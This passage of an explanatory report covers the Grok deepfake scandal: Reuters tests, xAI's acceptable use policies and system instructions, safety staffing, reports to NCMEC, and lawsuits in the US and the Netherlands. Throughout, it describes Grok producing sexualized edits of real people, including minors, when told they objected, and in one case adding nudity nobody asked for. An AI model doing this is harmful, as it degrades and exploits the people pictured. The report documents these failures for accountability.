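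Reuters then asked the companies for comment and ran 43 more prompts on 27 and 28 January. Grok complied with 29 of them, or 67%. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything between the two rounds, and with samples this small the drop could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama turned down every identical or near-identical request. When Grok did not comply, it described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it returned nothing, an error message or a picture of somebody else.

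In its trial, Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so its figures don't show how Grok handled the requests most likely to be criminal in the United States. Most of the reporters were men, and if Grok was laxer about men, as the Verge test suggests, it may have complied less often with requests for images of women. Reuters also found that @Grok was posting far fewer sexualized images than before. The block of 14 January therefore seems to have worked fairly well in public, where the images could humiliate people in front of strangers, but badly in private.

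Grok's protections for younger users also had problems. Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that rates media for families, reported on 22 January that even the chat companions built for teenagers began replying to teen accounts with explicit content during prolonged use.

Users were reportedly still making sexual deepfakes with Grok in June. Nobody seems to have repeated the Reuters trial since the winter, so it is hard to say how much xAI has improved the safeguards.

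In November the company told Newsweek that it "acted promptly to tighten its protections" when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok Imagine earlier in the year, and that it keeps adjusting them as abusers change tactics. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) quotes the statement, in which the company also said that the people responsible worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards." That may describe some users, but not the Reuters reporters, who stated openly that the person in the picture objected. The company also said that the protections should refuse *explicit* images of real people, but it is unclear whether it counts a bikini edit as explicit.

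"Promptly" also overstates how quickly X acted, since it announced its main block about two weeks after the trend took off and some eight months after the first reported cases. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's safety staff had repeatedly warned management that the company's AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. In June 2025, a post on X complaining about the edits drew more than 27 million views.

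### The rules for users

xAI's acceptable use policy lists what users may not do with Grok. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force from 2 January of that year, barred users from violating a person's privacy, depicting people "in a pornographic manner" and sexualizing or exploiting children. It did not mention undressing. A user who put a stranger in a bikini might have broken the privacy rule, but the policy left room for argument.

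SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which took effect on 14 August under the company's new name, bans "undressing or nudifying real persons" and any other alteration that places a real person in an intimate or sexual context. The old policy listed its prohibitions under illegal activities, whereas the new one covers "illegal, harmful, or abusive" activities and so forbids degrading edits even where they are legal. Its ban on circumventing Grok's protective measures is also more detailed than before.

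The clause predates August, but its exact date is uncertain. *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026), from the terms-archiving service ConductAtlas, finds it in a copy of the policy captured on 12 July. Another ConductAtlas record dates the policy's last update before August to 11 May. If that is right, the clause was in force by 11 May. xAI most likely added it after the scandal, although the records do not rule out an earlier revision. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) shows that by July xAI was quoting the clause in court as a rule that binds users.

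None of this wording restrains Grok. When Grok made sexualized pictures of minors around the new year, Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) described them as an apparent violation of xAI's policy. Strictly, the policy applies to "anyone using our Service", so the people who asked for the pictures broke it, but xAI did not break it by letting Grok comply. The policy's penalty, unchanged since 2025, is action against the user's account, up to termination.

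The terms of service for Grok's website and app go further in making users responsible, as X's own terms have done since January. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 27 October, define "User Content" as both what a person puts into Grok and what Grok returns. The company says that it is "not responsible" for this content and that the user is. The user must also cover the company's costs from claims over their use of Grok. These terms put Musk's comparison between prompting and uploading into a contract. The person in the photograph has usually not agreed to that contract, whatever legal force it has between the company and its customers.

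Users also promise in these terms that they have every consent needed for the company to use a pictured person's likeness. In the Reuters trial, reporters told Grok that the person pictured had not consented, and it usually made the image anyway. Grok had the information it needed to refuse, so requiring users to promise consent did not replace the need for a safeguard.

A less conspicuous change affects people who log in to Grok through X. xAI's *Terms of Service* of June 2025 and April 2026 let them choose whether to bring their X profile, including their date of birth, into their Grok account. Under the October terms, they agree that the company may import it. That could help xAI identify offenders or recognize minors, but it also gives the company a great deal of data about other users.

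### Grok's instructions

Written instructions for the model, rather than the user, can also be a safeguard. xAI publishes instructions for Grok on the code-sharing site GitHub. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* reported in January that these instructions barred Grok from helping anyone who clearly intended to create or distribute CSAM. They also directed it to assume good intent and avoid worst-case assumptions when users asked for images of young women. xAI had last updated the instructions two months earlier, before the surge.

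The instruction has some justification, since most people who type "girl" or "teenage" want nothing illegal, and a chatbot that suspected them all would be tiresome and often wrong. But it relies on the user's intent, which Grok cannot reliably know. Georges, an expert interviewed by Ars Technica, argued that this approach would fail even if every user were honest. Someone might want a picture of a girl at a swimming lesson to advertise a swimming school. If the training data link ordinary phrases to younger-looking or sexualized subjects, the model can still return a harmful image. Georges concluded that a sound system has to catch harmful results from innocent prompts as well as malicious ones. Screening the finished picture, as Salvaggio suggested, would do that without requiring Grok to guess users' motives.

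Outsiders also had little timely information about how xAI tested its models. Developers usually publish a model card, which describes a model's tests and limits, at release. The Verge noted that xAI took more than a month to publish one after releasing Grok 4 in July 2025.

### The people working on safety

For most of 2025 xAI's AI safety team consisted of two or three people, two sources told Siddiqui and colleagues, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. Its job was to prevent major harms such as users building cyberweapons, so its members probably spent little time on edited photographs. A small group of senior leaders oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour. Three of them announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving, just before xAI added its editing tools to X.

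X's safety staff struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact. Their filters were poorly suited to the problem, because X typically found CSAM by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal images, and newly generated images are not in any database. Musk had also made deep staff cuts at X after buying it in 2022. The Verge noted that Australia's online safety regulator had put the losses at 30% of trust and safety staff worldwide and 80% of safety engineers.

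xAI also seems to have loosened its approach on purpose, so small teams do not fully explain what happened. According to the Post's sources, the company at first told staff to skip sexual material when reviewing data, so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but had dropped that practice by the summer of 2025. From the spring of 2025 onwards, one person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to undress someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. That is one anonymous worker's impression, but it is close to the rate Reuters found in January 2026. Virginia now alleges that the company "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to win users, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Grok gained users during the scandal, with average daily downloads 72% higher from 1 to 19 January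 than in the same part of December.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that xAI advertised new safety jobs after the scandal, including one for building models to detect abusive content and another for managing its response to the police. It was also losing staff. Fortune (2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, the cofounder who led research and safety, announced his departure on 10 February. According to Futurism's *Safety Last*, a former employee who left early in the year told The Verge that safety was a "dead org at xAI" and was absent from the image model and everything else. Former staff may hold grudges, and Musk described the departures as part of a reorganization, but the new safety jobs suggest that xAI itself thought it had too few people working on safety.

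## How the promise was enforced and tested in court

xAI put numbers on its enforcement in July 2026, when it sued one of its own users. It stated in the complaint that it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC that year, "resulting in (at least) 244 arrests", according to Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) presented the suit as xAI's attempt to follow through on Musk's post, but by then enforcement was months old. Police in South Carolina had arrested the defendant, Terry Harwood, in February.

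### Suspensions, reports and arrests

The figures come from xAI and don't separate users who targeted children from users who targeted adults. NCMEC deals with child exploitation, so the reports, and probably most of the arrests, concern CSAM. The suspensions are the relevant figure for the women whose photos strangers edited in January to show them in bikinis, but the total doesn't show how many suspensions were for such edits. Suspending an account also doesn't necessarily keep its owner out. xAI alleges that Harwood opened several accounts under false identities.

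The July number of reports is puzzling because it is lower than the 2026 total of more than 127,000 that Fernández gave Senator Grassley in April, and a running total can't fall. xAI may have changed how it counted, perhaps by merging several reports about one user, but it is unclear which figure is more reliable. Using the July figure, there was about one arrest for every 300 reports. That isn't necessarily a poor result, since several reports can concern the same person and investigations take time.

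Whether a report leads to an arrest depends partly on what the company puts in it. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm suing xAI on behalf of people whose childhood photographs were altered by users, alleges that by early 2026 NCMEC had found 90% of xAI's reports useless to police because xAI "declined to include user information". But according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of NCMEC's own statement, xAI later resubmitted those reports with fuller details. Even so, some of them probably reached police in usable form only after a long delay.

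The plaintiffs also describe a case from after xAI said it had fixed the problem. They allege that the stepfather of Jane Doe 4, a woman in Wyoming, used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images from a photograph of her at age 11. xAI sent NCMEC one tip, in February 2026. According to the plaintiffs, the tip contained the original photograph but no generated images or IP address, and xAI did not answer investigators' repeated requests for the missing information, which delayed them for weeks. If so, this seems to contradict Fernández's assurance that xAI had included the fuller user details in every report of 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of NCMEC's August update says only that xAI included location information in "the majority of reports".

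No court has tested these allegations. NCMEC declined to comment on the case and xAI did not respond, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), an NPR story. NCMEC had written in March that because the law did not require details police need, many companies leave them out. xAI might therefore have met its legal duty and still sent a report that police could not use. Police eventually identified and charged the stepfather, but he died two days later, so no criminal trial will reveal what xAI sent.

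### xAI's suit against Terry Harwood

xAI sued Harwood, who is 67, on 14 July in the federal court in Wichita Falls, Texas. The complaint opens with a screenshot of Musk's post. It is probably the first suit by an AI developer against a user over what the developer's own system produced. Tech Brew's nearest comparison was a 2024 suit by Microsoft against a group that, Microsoft said, had stolen access keys to get at an image generator. Nobody has produced evidence that Harwood hacked Grok.

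xAI alleges that he uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children and used "misleading prompts" to turn them into sexually explicit images without the knowledge of the people pictured. Grok refused at first, xAI says, and he kept trying, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026). Harwood faces separate criminal charges in South Carolina and had not publicly answered the civil complaint when that article appeared.

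xAI accuses him of breaking its rules, including bans on violating a person's privacy or publicity rights, undressing real people and sexualizing children. It wants unspecified damages, a declaration that he broke the terms and an order permanently barring him from Grok. It also wants him to cover its costs if his alleged victims sue the company.

That last demand is based on an indemnification clause, in which one party to a contract promises to pay for claims made against the other. If a woman in one of the images sued xAI and won, xAI would pay her and then bill Harwood for the damages and its lawyers' fees. The clause, which Techdirt reprinted, covers claims "in any way related to" a person's use of the service, including claims over "User Content or Outputs". Under that wording, the user pays whether he or Grok counts as the maker of the image.

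The clause would not stop the woman from suing xAI or reduce what she could win. It affects only who pays afterwards, and it is worth little if the user has no money. xAI has reason to want it even if it expects to win every case, because lawyers are expensive. But by asking users to cover damages as well as legal fees, xAI allows for the possibility that a court will hold it liable for what Grok makes.

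Techdirt found no sign that any of Harwood's alleged victims had sued xAI, so for now he may have nothing to reimburse. The site has long argued that users, not platforms, should answer for unlawful content, but it objected that xAI's complaint left out the company's own part in building and promoting the tool.

Users may also never have agreed to the clause. On 13 August Judge Beth Labson Freeman, in California, refused to hold Grok user Austin Skaggs to xAI's terms in a privacy case unrelated to images. PPC Land (2026) reports that xAI had put the notice of its terms at the bottom of the sign-up page, in grey type on black, well away from the buttons. Freeman was ruling on a different clause, which sends disputes to Texas, but a user who never accepted the terms did not accept the indemnity either. Harwood's case is before another judge, Reed O'Connor, who need not follow Freeman. If Harwood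 doesn't defend himself, O'Connor may never hear the argument. No ruling in Harwood's case appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

### Suits by people in the images

xAI took Ashley St. Clair to court before it took Harwood. She sued in New York in January, saying Grok had made sexual images of her, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company "almost immediately countersued". xAI argued that X's terms required her to sue in Texas, and did not accuse her of making anything illegal.

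Judges have mostly agreed with xAI about where the dispute should be heard, but these rulings did not decide who is responsible for the pictures. In January a federal judge in New York declined for the time being to issue the immediate orders St. Clair wanted against the company, and asked why the case should not move to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal*, 2026). The court enforced the Texas clause on 23 June; unlike Skaggs, St. Clair had conceded that she had seen the terms. She asked a federal appeals court to intervene, but in July the New York judge refused to delay the transfer in the meantime (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images*, 2026). St. Clair has asked the Texas court to throw out xAI's suit against her as "jurisdictional bullying" (Law360, *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*,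 2026).

A South Carolina woman brought a proposed class action against xAI in California on 23 January. She had posted a photograph of herself fully clothed and found the next day that Grok had published a version showing her in a revealing bikini. The image stayed up for three days, and she missed work trying to get it removed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). She wants to represent everyone in the United States whom Grok depicted in a sexualized image without consent. Her claims include negligence, defective design and defamation.

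Her lawyers argue in Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that xAI skipped precautions that OpenAI and Google take, such as removing sexual and abusive pictures from the training data and having outsiders try to break the safeguards before release. They say each precaution would have prevented the deepfakes, which overstates what any single measure could do. NPR also reported that Google's and OpenAI's 2025 updates to their image tools let users strip people down to bikinis, so the industry standard may have been lower than the lawyers suggest. By July 2026 both companies' chatbots refused NPR's test request, while the free version of Grok returned a loading error.

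Three more plaintiffs have joined the case, including a woman whose father allegedly used Grok to make sexual images of her as a child. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reported that xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to move the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings against a user. To support the move, xAI argued that the three plaintiffs who use X had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice of new terms. Their lawyers replied that xAI had not shown which screens the plaintiffs saw. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, called the companies' choice of courts "a form of judge shopping", but three judges in Pitts's district have enforced the Texas clause in X's terms. Pitts let the plaintiffs keep their pseudonyms, but no decision on the transfer appears to have been reported.

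Three Tennessee teenagers filed another class action in March. On 14 July, the day xAI sued Harwood, their lawyers amended it to add Jane Doe 4 and another woman as plaintiffs and Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. The lawyers now say that the app used to make images of the Tennessee plaintiffs relied on Stability AI's tools. The two new plaintiffs say that the men who targeted them used Grok, so their claims test xAI's responsibility more directly. All five plaintiffs want damages and stronger safeguards.

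### Suits by governments and a British lawmaker

Baltimore has sued under consumer protection law, and Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, has brought a claim in London's High Court over whether a developer is responsible for what its users make. On 23 November, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon filed separate suits under their states' consumer protection laws against SpaceX, X, xAI and other defendants. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argued that for the companies "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). By his account, xAI left the safeguards weak to win users for a lagging product.

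Consumer protection law suits this argument because it covers how a business designs and sells its product, so the states may not have to prove who created each picture. Such laws also commonly ban misleading statements to customers, so X's January announcements about its safeguards could become part of the cases.

xAI's answer was close to Musk's original post. It called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", said that it suspends offenders' accounts and notifies police, and urged that the people who try to make such material "be prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law." None of that answers the claim about design. The states could agree with every word and still say that the companies sold an unsafe product.

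### Is a prompt the same as an upload?

The American cases may depend largely on whether courts accept the comparison in Musk's post between making an image with Grok and uploading one, because Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for content it helped create.

If a user uploads an abusive photograph to X, Section 230 generally protects X from civil claims over it. When a user asks Grok to undress someone in an ordinary photograph, xAI's model creates the abusive image. Musk could be right that the two users deserve the same punishment, but the company's role is different in the second case.

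xAI's side of the argument rests on the user's choice of victim and alteration. In the Harwood complaint xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", which is the pen comparison in legal language. American courts have used similar words. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website keeps its protection when people misuse neutral tools it provides, but loses it when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. xAI would do best under that test where the user spelled out every detail and Grok added nothing of its own.

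The plaintiffs can reply that the user supplied a lawful picture and a few words, and that the model generated the nude or nearly nude body that makes the result abusive. Grok also sometimes went further than the request. Berger Montague cites a reporter's August 2025 test in which Grok produced topless videos of Taylor Swift although the reporter had not asked for nudity.

The plaintiffs seem to have the stronger argument, especially where the user did not ask for nudity, but no US court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers Grok's images. Some claims may not depend on the answer. The March plaintiffs also rely on federal trafficking law, for which Section 230 has a limited exception. Section 230 also does not block federal criminal charges.

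Even without that protection, the plaintiffs would still have to prove their case, for example by showing that xAI was negligent and that its negligence caused the harm. xAI could argue that a user's deliberate crime caused it. That defence would be fairly strong against a claim by one of Harwood's alleged victims, if he really did persist after Grok refused. It would be much weaker for the January edits on X, where @Grok carried out plain requests. It would not help at all with requests like those in the Reuters test, in which reporters told Grok that the person pictured objected.

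A user's guilt does not rule out xAI's liability, because civil law often lets a victim hold more than one party responsible for the same harm. A jury could convict Harwood on every charge, and a civil court could still find that xAI had released a defective product. Jane Doe 4's complaint about the report to NCMEC concerns something only the company could have done, regardless of her stepfather's guilt.

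### The Dutch order

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, won an urgent order against xAI and X from the Amsterdam District Court on 26 March. According to Reuters, this was one of the first times a judge had addressed xAI's responsibility for tools that can make sexualized images.

The companies told the court that they too wanted to stop nonconsensual undressing and CSAM, and pointed to their terms of service and new safeguards (Amsterdam District Court, *Interim Judgement*, 2026). xAI said it had strengthened its protections for children around 4 January, the day after Musk's post. If so, it began changing Grok several days before its first public restriction. xAI also said that by 20 January it had restricted revealing images of real people worldwide, but the results CBS News and Reuters got from Grok later that month do not fit well with that claim.

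The judge was not persuaded either. The companies had said that Grok could not produce CSAM, but also that nobody could guarantee complete compliance. They had not clearly explained why the new measures seemed to leave out the standalone Grok app. On 9 March, Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualized video from a photograph of a real man, and Grok did not check whether he had consented. Three days earlier, the companies' lawyers had denied in writing that Grok allowed such images.

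For images of real people, the judge relied on European data protection law. Altering a photograph of a recognizable person means processing their personal data, and xAI's privacy policy names xAI as responsible for the data of Dutch residents. The judge could therefore examine what xAI did with the photograph without first deciding whether the user or Grok created the result. For CSAM, which may show children who do not exist, Offlimits relied on the general Dutch law of civil wrongs.

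The court banned xAI from using Grok to undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and from producing or distributing CSAM there. X may not offer Grok while it breaks either ban. The penalty for disobeying is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Offlimits (2026), the winning side, argues that xAI must in practice switch the function off everywhere, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photograph lives. The order is interim, and a full trial could still end differently. It is unclear whether xAI has had to pay any of the penalty.
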